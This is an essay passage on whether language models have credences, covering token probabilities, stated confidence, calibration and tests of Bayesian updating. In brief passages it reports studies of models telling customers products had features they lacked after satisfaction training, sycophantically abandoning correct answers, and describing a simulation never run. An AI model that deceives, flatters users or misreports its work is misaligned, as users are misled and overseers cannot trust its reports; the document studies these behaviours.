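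A model produces one token at a time, so to make answers that mean Paris less likely, it has to change the probability of its first token, before the wording is fixed as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". This requires an estimate of how likely its answer is to mean Paris, however it is phrased. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model has such estimates at each point in its answer, a small additional circuit is enough to make this adjustment.

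To test the explanation, they trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Each add-on was trained to predict the distribution of the model's own answers to a school mathematics question from the question alone. The models were well calibrated where this was easy to learn and less so where it was hard. It was hardest when the model reasoned step by step, because the model then usually can't predict its answer before doing the working.

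In that situation the frequency of an answer is not a degree of confidence. Base models that reasoned step by step on these questions were underconfident, in that their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Suppose the right answer comes up 60 times out of 100 and the other 40 answers are scattered. The 60% measures how often the model reasons correctly, and anyone who saw all 100 answers would be far more than 60% confident in the most common one.

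For questions that need no working, the explanation implies that some internal state of a base model tracks the meaning of the answer it is likely to give. This state is closer to a credence than a bare token probability, because it concerns what the answer means, but it is still an estimate of what the model will say. Nakkiran and colleagues note that the estimate doesn't require information about which answer is correct. The model's estimates match the facts when its training text does, so Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

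### Saying yes and being confident

Suppose you know that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and someone offers you a prize for correctly guessing the next toss. You should say "heads" every time you get this offer. Your credence in heads is 0.7, but the chance that you will say "heads" is 1.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, use a biased coin to distinguish three sets of probabilities that a model might produce. The first describes how text continues, and it may favour "heads" because people write "heads" more often. The second describes the best response to a request for a prediction, and it gives heads a probability of 1. Only the third, which gives heads 0.7, describes the coin. Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers make a category error when they call a post-trained model overconfident because its token probabilities are higher than its accuracy. The probabilities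 of a model trained to answer correctly are not meant to match its accuracy.

The assent ratio can also differ from the model's credence. If training rewarded correct answers, a model with a credence of 0.75 that Fincher directed the film should have an assent ratio close to 1.

In practice, developers limit this tendency by penalising the model for moving too far from its pretrained probabilities. With the standard penalty, the best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is the answer's expected reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two answers have original probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which are also their chances of being right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. The first answer's probability rises to 0.78 if *β* is 1 and to 0.95 if *β* is 0.2,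 although the evidence is the same in both cases. So the probability depends on a setting the developer chooses, much as it depends on the temperature the user chooses. But the developer's setting affects the weights, so reading the probabilities at the training temperature doesn't remove its effect.

The better-supported answer keeps the higher probability in this example. After post-training, token probabilities can therefore carry information about a model's confidence without being equal to it. Researchers often use this information by rescaling the probabilities to match observed accuracy, and the calibrated values can differ from the confidence stated in the model's output.

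A model's statements can also differ from the facts available to it in ways that rescaling cannot fix. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their ratio measures only "revealed belief" and would fail for a model that can lie. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how the reward affects this. They had assistants help customers choose products, and varied the information the assistant had about a feature the customer wanted. They compared a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded user satisfaction. When the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature, the share of replies claiming that the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the assistant had no information about whether the product had the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

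Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same features and treated the probability of the first answer token as its belief. They concluded that the training had reduced the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it had confused the model about what was true. Since their measure of belief is itself a token probability, the experiment compares the model's answers to a customer with its answers in a quiz. The difference shows that a model's chance of asserting something depends heavily on the occasion, so a researcher who wants the model's credence has to explain why one occasion reveals it and another doesn't.

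The user's own opinion can also shift an answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced how this happens, using science questions that a model answered correctly until the user said he believed a wrong answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the opinion began to affect the processing at the end of the prompt around layer 12, but the model settled on an answer only from layer 17. A small set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) carried the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the false agreement and had little effect on accuracy when the user gave no opinion.

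When a user disagrees with a model's right answer, the probability of that answer may fall because the model has lowered its credence, or because it is deferring to the user while still confident of the answer. Other people's opinions are often evidence, so a model that took the user to be an expert might reasonably lower its credence. The probability falls in both cases, so the fall alone can't show whether the model changed its mind or deferred.

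### Whether the state aims at truth

Hofweber and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, which applies even if a model's states represent the world and someone finds the right way to measure them. A false belief is defective. A man who falsely believes that he is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but he could imagine it without making one. So a state is a belief only if truth is part of its standard of correctness.

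Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states so that they help predict text. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state that does this well does everything it is supposed to do. The model may develop an accurate picture of the world because accuracy helps with prediction. But if a simpler, inaccurate picture predicted the text better, it would still meet the standard that applies to the model. They conclude that models given only ordinary pretraining generally have no beliefs. The assent ratio can still be computed for such a model, but it would not measure the strength of a belief.

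This argument may prove too much. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, and a false belief can sometimes serve those ends better than a true one. If the process that shaped a system sets the standard for its states, human beliefs don't aim at truth either. Someone might answer that parts of the brain have the job of getting things right because that helps us survive. But parts of a base model might likewise have the job of getting things right because that helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what exactly gives a state truth as its standard.

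They suggest three ways in which a model might meet this standard: post-training that rewards truthful answers, perception through something like a camera, or pretraining on text that people selected for its truth. Text that merely happens to be true would not be enough. Two models could therefore have identical weights, one trained on text that editors chose because it was true and the other on the same text gathered by luck. They would respond to evidence and choose between options in the same way, yet by this standard only the first would have beliefs. Functionalists can't accept this result, because they hold that a state's causes and effects alone settle what it is.

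Most models in use have gone through post-training, so the argument matters less if post-training supplies the missing aim at truth. Hofweber and colleagues themselves note that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human feedback rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, and that truth plays no part in the reward. This is too sweeping, since raters catch many errors and developers reward correct final answers in mathematics. But feedback can also weaken a model's connection to the truth. In the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues measured how strongly the assistant's claims depended on the information it had, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Training for user satisfaction reduced the figure from 0.575 to 0.269. Whether post-training makes a model's states aim at truth therefore depends on what the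 developers reward.

There is also evidence that post-training doesn't create the states in question. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base and post-trained versions of two models and found that almost the same direction in internal activity separates true statements from false ones in both versions of each model. A classifier built from the base version of Llama 3.1 sorted statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy when applied to the post-trained version, compared with 94.7% for a classifier built from the post-trained version itself.

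Hofweber and colleagues could reply that post-training gives an existing state a new purpose, as a family might turn a barn into a house without rebuilding it. But the barn becomes a house because people start living in it. Likewise, the reply is convincing only if post-training changes what the state does in the model, for instance by giving it more influence over what the model asserts. If post-training changes only what the developers hope for, it is hard to see why that should turn something that is not a belief into one.

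### Asking the model

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability. Someone who wants to give correct answers should always predict "heads" for the biased coin, but should answer 0.7 when asked how likely heads is. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the probability of guessing "heads" towards 1, but not the probability the model states. The stated probability is also a natural candidate if, as Buchanan and Dogramaci hold, a credence is a belief about how probable something is.

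Keeling and Street point out that the number a model outputs is a random draw. A model that outputs "95%" might have output "80%" on another run. A researcher can deal with this by asking the same question many times. If nearly all replies lie between 93% and 97%, the randomness matters little.

A more serious objection is that models learned to talk about confidence from people. A person who says she is 90% sure usually says so because she is about that confident, but a model might say it because people write such things in similar contexts. Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated. They attribute this to limits in the models' knowledge and reasoning, which better training could reduce, whereas they think a token probability would measure the wrong thing even in a perfect model.

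A model's stated confidence may also change when it is converted between words and numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a test in which a model converts a probability between 0 and 100 into a word or short phrase, then converts the phrase back into a number. Each model was given 30 numbers, five times each. If a model turned 60 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, a listener who read "likely" as 75 would overestimate the model's confidence by 15 points. Such a gap may mean that the model uses too few phrases to mark fine differences, or that it uses the same phrase inconsistently in the two directions. Either way, the gap would not show that the model has no definite level of confidence.

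### Looking for a state behind the answers

The remaining candidate is an internal confidence state, a pattern in the model's activations that carries information about how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers usually look for one by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the pattern carrying it is a credence. Keeling and Street observe that a probe would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth.

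In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) try to infer a hidden state from models' responses. They gave nine models 500 cases of each of three kinds: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, working out whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and predicting the result of a social science experiment. For each case, they collected 16 separate responses: one numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They then estimated a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, that best accounted for all 16.

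Their statistical model assumes that the stated probability varies randomly around *z* and that the chance of a "yes" decision rises with *z*:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1 - P(\text{yes})} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{z}{1 - z}$$

Here *α* determines how high the hidden value *z* must be before "yes" becomes the more likely decision, and *β* (unrelated to the training penalty) determines how sharply the decision depends on *z*. If *α* is 0 and *β* is 2, a *z* of 0.75 gives a 90% chance of "yes".

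The single number *z* predicted the responses of the most capable models well. When Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable.

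This method can also check how good a measurement verbal confidence is. Smolin and Wilder predicted each response once from all the others and once from the stated probability alone. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over guessing that all the other responses gave together. For example, if all the other responses put 90% of cases in the right order, the stated probability alone would put at least 86% in the right order. In weak models it did considerably worse. So the case for trusting what a model says about its confidence is stronger for recent, capable models than Keeling and Street's 2024 objections suggest, at least when the model has no incentive to please anyone.

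The hidden number summarises the model's behaviour, however, and Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have found it in the network. They also set its scale using the stated probabilities, so their method can't show whether those probabilities consistently overstate or understate the model's confidence. And several internal states that respond to the same features of a case could produce the same pattern as a single state.

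In another of their experiments, two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reasoned about each case five separate times and gave a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The same weights and the same evidence can therefore lead to different levels of confidence, depending on how the reasoning goes. This suggests that, when a question takes some working out, the credence belongs to a particular run of the model, together with the text it has produced so far. A person who thinks through a problem twice may also end up more confident the second time, but she can usually remember the first attempt and compare the two, while each run of a model starts without access to the others.

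## Whether the model's confidence responds to evidence

Bayes' rule is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds on a proposition are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

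Suppose you have a credence of 0.3 that your neighbour is on holiday, and then notice post piling up behind her door. You think this is four times as likely if she is away as if she is at home. The odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, and your credence rises to 12/19, or about 0.63. The multiplier, 4, is the likelihood ratio. Evidence should raise your confidence if the ratio is above 1 and lower it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is irrelevant.

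### Reading a sentence and learning that it is true

A language model always responds to evidence in one sense, because every next-token probability depends on the text before it. If a user adds "Her post is piling up" to a prompt, the probability of "Yes" after "Is she away?" will almost certainly change.

Bayes' rule holds automatically for text in a fixed order. Because the probability of a longer text is the product of its token probabilities, a model's probability for a continuation after an added sentence must equal its probability for the sentence followed by the continuation, divided by its probability for the sentence alone. This is also true of an untrained model with random weights, which has no credences about what the text describes.

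Updating a credence takes more than this, because reading a sentence is different from learning that it is true. Someone who reads "Her post is piling up" learns that somebody wrote it. How much they can infer about her post depends on whether the sentence comes from a neighbour's message, a detective novel or a list of example sentences.

A user's opinion is also evidence, and how much it shifts a model's confidence should depend on how reliable the user is. If the model estimates that a user is right about 60% of the time on a certain kind of yes-or-no question, his opinion should multiply the odds of the answer he favors by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A much larger shift looks like deference. *BASIL* (2025) describes a similar test, which compares a model's probabilities after new information with those that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior. The test covers only the probabilities that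 models give when asked, without assuming that these match an internal state.

Bayes' rule for propositions also connects probabilities that a model computes from different texts. To find how likely the post is to pile up if the neighbour is away, a researcher has to give the model a text that mentions her absence first. To find how likely she is to be away if the post has piled up, the researcher needs a text that mentions the post first. The way the model computes its probabilities doesn't guarantee that the two results will be consistent with Bayes' rule, so it is informative if they are.

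### Expected and actual updates

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this fit on base models in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*. In one of their examples, a speaker has been discussing literature and is about to name a favourite author. The researchers recorded the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as the next words. They then added that the speaker prefers reading social observers, and recorded both probabilities again. In separate runs, they put each author's name first and recorded the probability of "social observers".

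Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the update that Bayes' rule calls for and the one that occurs. For two rival classes *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> (here, the authors) and evidence *x*, it is

$$\mathrm{BCC} = \mathrm{Corr}\left(\log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)},\ \log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}\right)$$

The first quantity is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the second is the change in the logarithm of the odds. Imran and colleagues computed both for 6,460 combinations from ten categories, using models from five families. Results for three of the families were as follows:

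| Model family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Size of updates (1 = correct) | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models did better. Across all the models, the correlation between the BCC and the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.91. (Fluri and colleagues had found in 2023 that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5. Imran and colleagues suspect that this was because the earlier measure counted the size of errors, which can penalise a model for being confident.)

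However, the updates were much too small. If a model updated at the rate of the largest Qwen model, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would roughly double the odds, so a credence of 0.3 would rise to 0.46 instead of 0.63. Part of this shortfall may come from the measurement. The probability of the phrase "social observers" depends on how common the phrase is as well as on what we can infer from it about the speaker. This adds noise to the expected updates, which makes the measured slope too shallow even if the underlying updates are the right size. Imran and colleagues did find that the shortfall was greatest for the least probable pieces of evidence.

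They also warn that the probability of an author's name may not be a good stand-in for a belief that the model would act on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) partly addresses this by applying the same correlation to models' internal and stated beliefs during strategic games. In early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones. The updates got worse as the games went on.

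### Answering at once and working it out

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) reached a more negative conclusion about much newer models. They found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they have to answer without first writing out their reasoning.

One of their two tests is a game of 20 Questions in which the model tries to identify an animal. After each answer, the researchers had the model judge how well each candidate animal fitted all the answers so far. They separately obtained the model's probability for each answer given each animal, and combined these by Bayes' rule. For example, if the model gives otters a 0.95 probability of swimming and foxes 0.3, a "yes" to "Does it swim?" should roughly triple the odds of otter over fox. The test checks whether the model's judgements are consistent with each other, regardless of what it knows about the animals.

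The other test, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer. Each of its five worlds contains eight invented proteins and six possible experiments, and the prompt gives the prior probabilities and the statistics needed to interpret every result. In a smaller version with four proteins, one experimental result was about 29 times more likely for a protein called Xylocorein than for its only serious rival. The four proteins started with equal probabilities, so Xylocorein's probability should have risen to 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 0.643 when it answered immediately and exactly 0.967 when it reasoned first.

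This example is fairly typical. Without reasoning, the better models often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability, and the weaker ones did no better than guessing. In both tests, every model's final probability for the right answer was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own questions or experiments. With reasoning, errors almost disappeared in ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals.

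A harder version of ProteinWorld requires a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without access to a computer it described a simulation it had not run and gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and gave 27%.

Those results are compatible with the correlation Imran and colleagues reported, because a correlation can be high even if every update is less than half the correct size. Filbry and colleagues measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. By that measure, giving Xylocorein 0.643 was a large error, even though the probability moved in the right direction.

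The success of reasoning models is harder to interpret as evidence about credences. ProteinWorld supplies every number that Bayes' rule needs, so solving it shows only that a model can do a calculation, which a spreadsheet can also do. The animal game is more relevant, because the probabilities that go into the rule are the model's own. But Filbry and colleagues used the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for models without reasoning and stated probabilities for models with it, which makes the two groups hard to compare. A post-trained model that thinks otter probably fits may say "Yes" almost every time, for the same reason that a person guessing the biased coin should always say "heads". Some of the improvement may therefore come from switching to a better measure.

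Still, there is no good reason to disqualify a posterior because the model needed a thousand words of working to reach it. The doctor with the test result may also need to work out her answer on paper. It becomes her credence because she relies on it afterwards, and the same standard can apply to a number that a model has written down.

### Errors in the numbers that go into the rule

A person's posterior can be correct even if it doesn't follow by Bayes' rule from the probabilities she states. Suppose the doctor says, when asked, that the test comes back positive for half of healthy patients, when the true figure is 10%. With a prior of 0.1 and a test that detects 90% of infections, her stated figures imply a posterior of about 0.17. But experience leads her to say 0.5, which is correct. The obvious explanation is that her judgement doesn't rely on the false positive rate she stated.

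Something similar seems to happen in language models. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke et al., 2026) compares models' updates with those that Bayes' rule gives from the models' own priors and likelihoods. Some ways of having a model take evidence into account produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often led to better task performance than exact Bayesian calculation.

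Chen, Jörke and colleagues conclude that some of the models' probabilities about the world are wrong, so reasoning perfectly from them gives bad results. Alternatively, the models may contain better information than their stated likelihoods express, as with the doctor. Either way, inconsistency alone doesn't show that a model handles evidence badly, because the test results depend both on how the model updates and on whether the researchers have found the probabilities it updates with.

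A match with Bayes' rule can also mislead. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats a psychology experiment with GPT-4o and Claude, and reports that their posteriors, like people's, were close to those computed from their own priors and likelihoods. But in one of the studies, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, because the models assigned the evidence zero probability if the hypothesis was false. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of 1 whatever the prior was, so a match reveals little about how a model combines priors and likelihoods.

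Simpler experiments make it easier to tell bad priors from bad updating. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) put the results of biased coin flips in the prompt. Given enough flips, the models' predictions shifted much as Bayes' rule requires, and the errors came mainly from poor starting assumptions about the coin. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found badly calibrated priors and orderly updating, except that the models gave older evidence too little weight, which would make sense if the coin's bias were changing over time.

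Models handle messier evidence less well. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama 3.1 70B estimate an opponent's hand in two-player poker. Its 1,084 estimates were slightly closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the cards and the opponent's play implied together. The model also gave too little weight to how common each type of hand is, a mistake called base-rate neglect that people make too.

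### Changes of confidence without new evidence

A credence should also stay the same when nothing relevant has happened. More precisely, Bayesians require a person's present credence to equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by their probabilities. Before the doctor runs her test, she gives a probability of 0.18 to a positive result, which would raise her credence to 0.5, and 0.82 to a negative result, which would lower it to about 0.012. The weighted average is 0.1, her present credence. If she expected the test to raise her credence on average, she should already have raised it. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value a martingale.

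Falck, Wang and Holmes proposed this as a test for language models in *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, and found violations in three experiments. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, later applied it to models that reason in writing. They gave six models forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated how confident it sounded at each step. He and colleagues then fitted a straight line that predicts the change in confidence, Δ*b*, from the earlier confidence, *b*:

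$$\Delta b = M b + \text{constant} + \text{error}$$

The slope *M*, the Martingale Score, should be 0. It was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions in which a single model reasoned step by step. The average was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. At a score of 0.1, if one answer starts at a confidence of 0.8 and another at 0.4, the gap between them grows by an average of 0.04 per step. Reasoning seemed to move the models further toward the views they started with. In forecasting, settings with scores further from 0 also had less accurate final probabilities, so the models weren't just becoming more confident in correct answers.

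Models show the opposite pattern when they receive data from outside. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes models choosing experiments and revising their beliefs after each result. They overreacted, with the first result overwriting most of the prior belief.

However, a believer's confidence can change predictably even if she updates correctly, because the martingale property need only hold under her own probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to many events, of which only 60% happen. Her forecasts will fall on average as news comes in, and anyone who knows her record can predict this, but she may still be following Bayes' rule from bad priors.

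Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, avoided this problem by using the model's own answers as the new information. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous text, and recorded its probabilities before each answer. The answers came from the model's own probabilities and added no outside information, so the average probabilities should have stayed level. Instead, they drifted for roughly the first five answers before settling down.

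The drift may be the effect of a strange instruction, from which the model recovers once it has some normal answers to go on. Kim and colleagues instead regard the settled probabilities as the model's real belief, which it takes a while to reach. But on a set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked in the ordinary way, and only 50% when they took the most frequent answer from these sequences. When they put five ordinary answers in the prompt first, most of the drift disappeared and accuracy returned to 78%.

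Passing the test would not prove much either. Someone could draw a ball at random from an urn of seven red balls and three blue ones, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The expected share of red balls after each draw equals the share before it, so the share is a martingale, but the draws aren't evidence about anything outside the urn. A model that tended to repeat its earlier answers could behave the same way. Kim and colleagues describe the martingale property as necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient.

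Rewording a question is a more everyday test of stability. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the probability of at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, and it gave 3%. When they asked in a separate chat whether the death toll would "reach four figures", it gave 10%. They tried 30 groups of related questions, some of them rewordings and others linked by simple logic. In separate chats, almost every model's answers broke the rules of probability more than half the time on each kind of question. When the questions came one after another in the same chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers did so in 10% of the groups and Gemma 4 31B's in only one of the 30.

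Those figures somewhat overstate the problem, because the researchers counted any difference at all and sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. Some of the rewordings also change the meaning slightly, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But the improvement within a single chat is too large to dismiss. It suggests that models make their probabilities consistent with those already in the chat, and that without these, the model may have no precise probability underlying its answers.

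Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show a model's reliance on the text of the conversation even more clearly in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They had models secretly choose one of ten numbers or named things, then answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they asked in a copy of the conversation which item the model had chosen. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's choice changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% of turns with named things. Reasoning made some models more stable and others less. The choices stayed the same only when they were written in the conversation.

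A person who thinks of a number remembers it. These models may never have picked one, since a model can write "I've chosen" without choosing, and they answered each later question in a way that suited the conversation so far. The experiment shows that a model's answers can be consistent over a whole conversation without any constant state behind them. It doesn't show that a model's confidence about Fincher and *Fight Club* varies in the same way, because training has fixed the relevant information in the weights.

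### Updating in a conversation and changing the weights

In the experiments so far, evidence changed the model's input text but not its weights. If a user mentions that his neighbour is on holiday and then opens a new chat, the model returns to its old prior unless other software has saved a note. A person who learned the same thing would normally still believe it the next day.

This is a real difference, but it doesn't rule out credences. A man with severe amnesia can weigh evidence during a conversation and be fairly confident of his conclusion, though he will forget it within an hour. Evidence in the prompt can likewise change a short-lived credence that belongs to one run of the model.

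Training does make lasting changes, but it responds to text differently from ordinary learning. Unless developers remove the duplicates, a thousand copies of the same press release push the weights in the same direction a thousand times, although together they are hardly better evidence than one copy. A separate question is whether a change to one fact in the weights spreads to related facts, as it should if the model draws inferences from it.

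Developers can also use training to change how a model updates. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, Google Research describes fine-tuning a model on the guesses of a Bayesian program. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user whose preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time are unknown, then learns which flight the user preferred. The program starts with a probability for every possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

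In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B to see what this training changes. The original version agreed with the program's best recommendation about a third of the time, no better than chance. A version trained on users' actual choices agreed 69% of the time, and one trained on the program's guesses agreed 84% of the time, although those guesses were sometimes wrong. A likely reason for the difference is that nobody can know a user's preferences in the first round, so training on actual choices rewards lucky guesses, while the program's guesses depend only on the evidence available.

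The researchers then used probes to recover the program's probabilities for the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions. The probes were more accurate in the version trained on the program's guesses. To test whether these internal states affected the recommendations, the researchers replaced part of the activity with a pattern typical of another preference, such as a strong liking for cheap flights. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, it should. The version trained on the program's guesses scored 77%, where 50% is chance, and the version trained on actual choices scored 52%. Random patterns of the same strength had almost no effect.

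So the second version contained information about the user's preferences that it largely failed to use in its recommendations. For the version trained on the program's guesses, this is some of the best evidence that a state which tracks evidence also affects the model's behavior. But the effects were only partial. The researchers had to alter 33 positions in the text across eight layers to produce them, and the model still made mistakes. They conclude that it is not a fully genuine Bayesian decision maker.

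They also tested whether the model carries a belief from one round to the next, as the program does, or goes back over all the evidence each time. They blocked some of the connections between parts of the conversation so that only one method could work. Agreement with the program fell from 84% to 68% when the model had to go back over the evidence, and to 56% when it had to pass a belief along. This is only a hint, since both restrictions reduced agreement, but it suggests that the model works mostly from the whole record. A model that does this, like a person who rereads her notes before each decision, can respond to evidence just as well as one that keeps a running total, but it may be a mistake to look for a credence stored between decisions.

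### How accurate the updating has to be

In judging whether a model has credences, how its confidence responds to evidence matters more than whether it follows Bayes' rule exactly. Its confidence should rise with evidence for a claim and fall with evidence against it, change more when the evidence is stronger, and depend on what the evidence shows about the world rather than on its wording. Matching Bayes' rule exactly is neither necessary nor sufficient for having credences, since people have them without matching it and a spreadsheet can match it without having any.

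By this standard, language models respond fairly well to the direction and strength of evidence. Even base models from before 2025 changed their confidence in the right direction about three quarters of the time, on rather artificial evidence. That rate would be poor for a measuring instrument, but many of the failures may involve evidence that barely favoured either side. Recent models that reason before answering can come very close to the correct posterior.

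Stability is the weaker point. When Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3% to 10% because the question mentioned "four figures", its odds rose by a factor of 3.6. That is nearly as much as your odds that your neighbour is away should rise when you see post piling up behind the door. If a change of wording can have as much effect as fairly good evidence, a single pair of answers can't show that a model has responded to the evidence. A researcher would need to ask the question in many wordings, with and without the evidence, and check that the evidence makes a difference beyond the effect of wording. A person whose confidence shifted this much with each rephrasing would still have a credence, but a vague one, better described by a range than by a single number.

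## Whether confidence in premises shapes confidence in conclusions

A credence should affect your confidence in whatever it bears on, even if the conclusion is about a different topic or is worded differently. For example, if uncollected post behind your neighbour's door makes you more confident that she is on holiday, it should also make you more confident that her flat is empty and that knocking is pointless.

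Suppose your credence that she is on holiday (*p*) is 0.8. If she is, you give 0.9 to her flat being empty tonight (*q*), since a friend may be staying there. These two numbers set a minimum for your credence in *q*:

$$P(q) \ge P(q \mid p)\,P(p) = 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$$

The exact figure depends on how likely the flat is to be empty if she isn't on holiday. If you put that probability at 0.2, your credence in *q* should be 0.72 + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.76.

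Coherent probabilities alone wouldn't show that a model had inferred one from the others. A researcher would have to lower the model's confidence in *p*, say to 0.1, with information that bears on *q* only through *p*, such as a colleague's remark that the trip fell through. She would then check that the model's two conditional probabilities for *q* haven't changed and that its confidence in *q* falls to about 0.27. She would also need to try other wordings and more distant conclusions, such as how much electricity the flat will use this week.

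### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

Some states carry information and help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. The philosopher Stephen Stich called them subdoxastic in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). One of his examples comes from the psychologist E. H. Hess, who showed men two nearly identical photographs of a face, one with the pupils enlarged. The men found that one more attractive but couldn't say why. Some state in them had registered the larger pupils and influenced their judgement, but it seems wrong to say they believed the pupils were larger.

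Stich thinks two things set beliefs apart from such states. People can normally become aware of their beliefs and report them. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help someone infer almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose English speakers' brains store a certain grammatical rule, and a linguist believes that Chomsky is seriously mistaken if English has this rule. She will probably conclude that he is mistaken if she also believes that English has the rule, but she won't if her brain merely stores it. The stored rule does little besides help her understand sentences and judge whether they are grammatical.

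The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that vision works by inference from the stimulation of the retina, and that we have some reason to call the stimulations beliefs because the visual system uses them as premises. Stich replied that we should instead stop assuming that only beliefs can take part in inference. His reply fits neural networks well, since it allows a model's layers to carry out something like inference without every intermediate pattern of activity being a credence.

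A language model's confidence would be subdoxastic if it influenced the answer to one kind of question and hardly anything else. One model that Tsvilodub and colleagues trained had an even more isolated state, which carried information about a user's preferences but had almost no effect on the model's recommendations. To be more like a belief, a model's confidence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* should also affect the model's confidence that the director of *Fight Club* made *Seven*.

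### Changing one fact and checking its consequences

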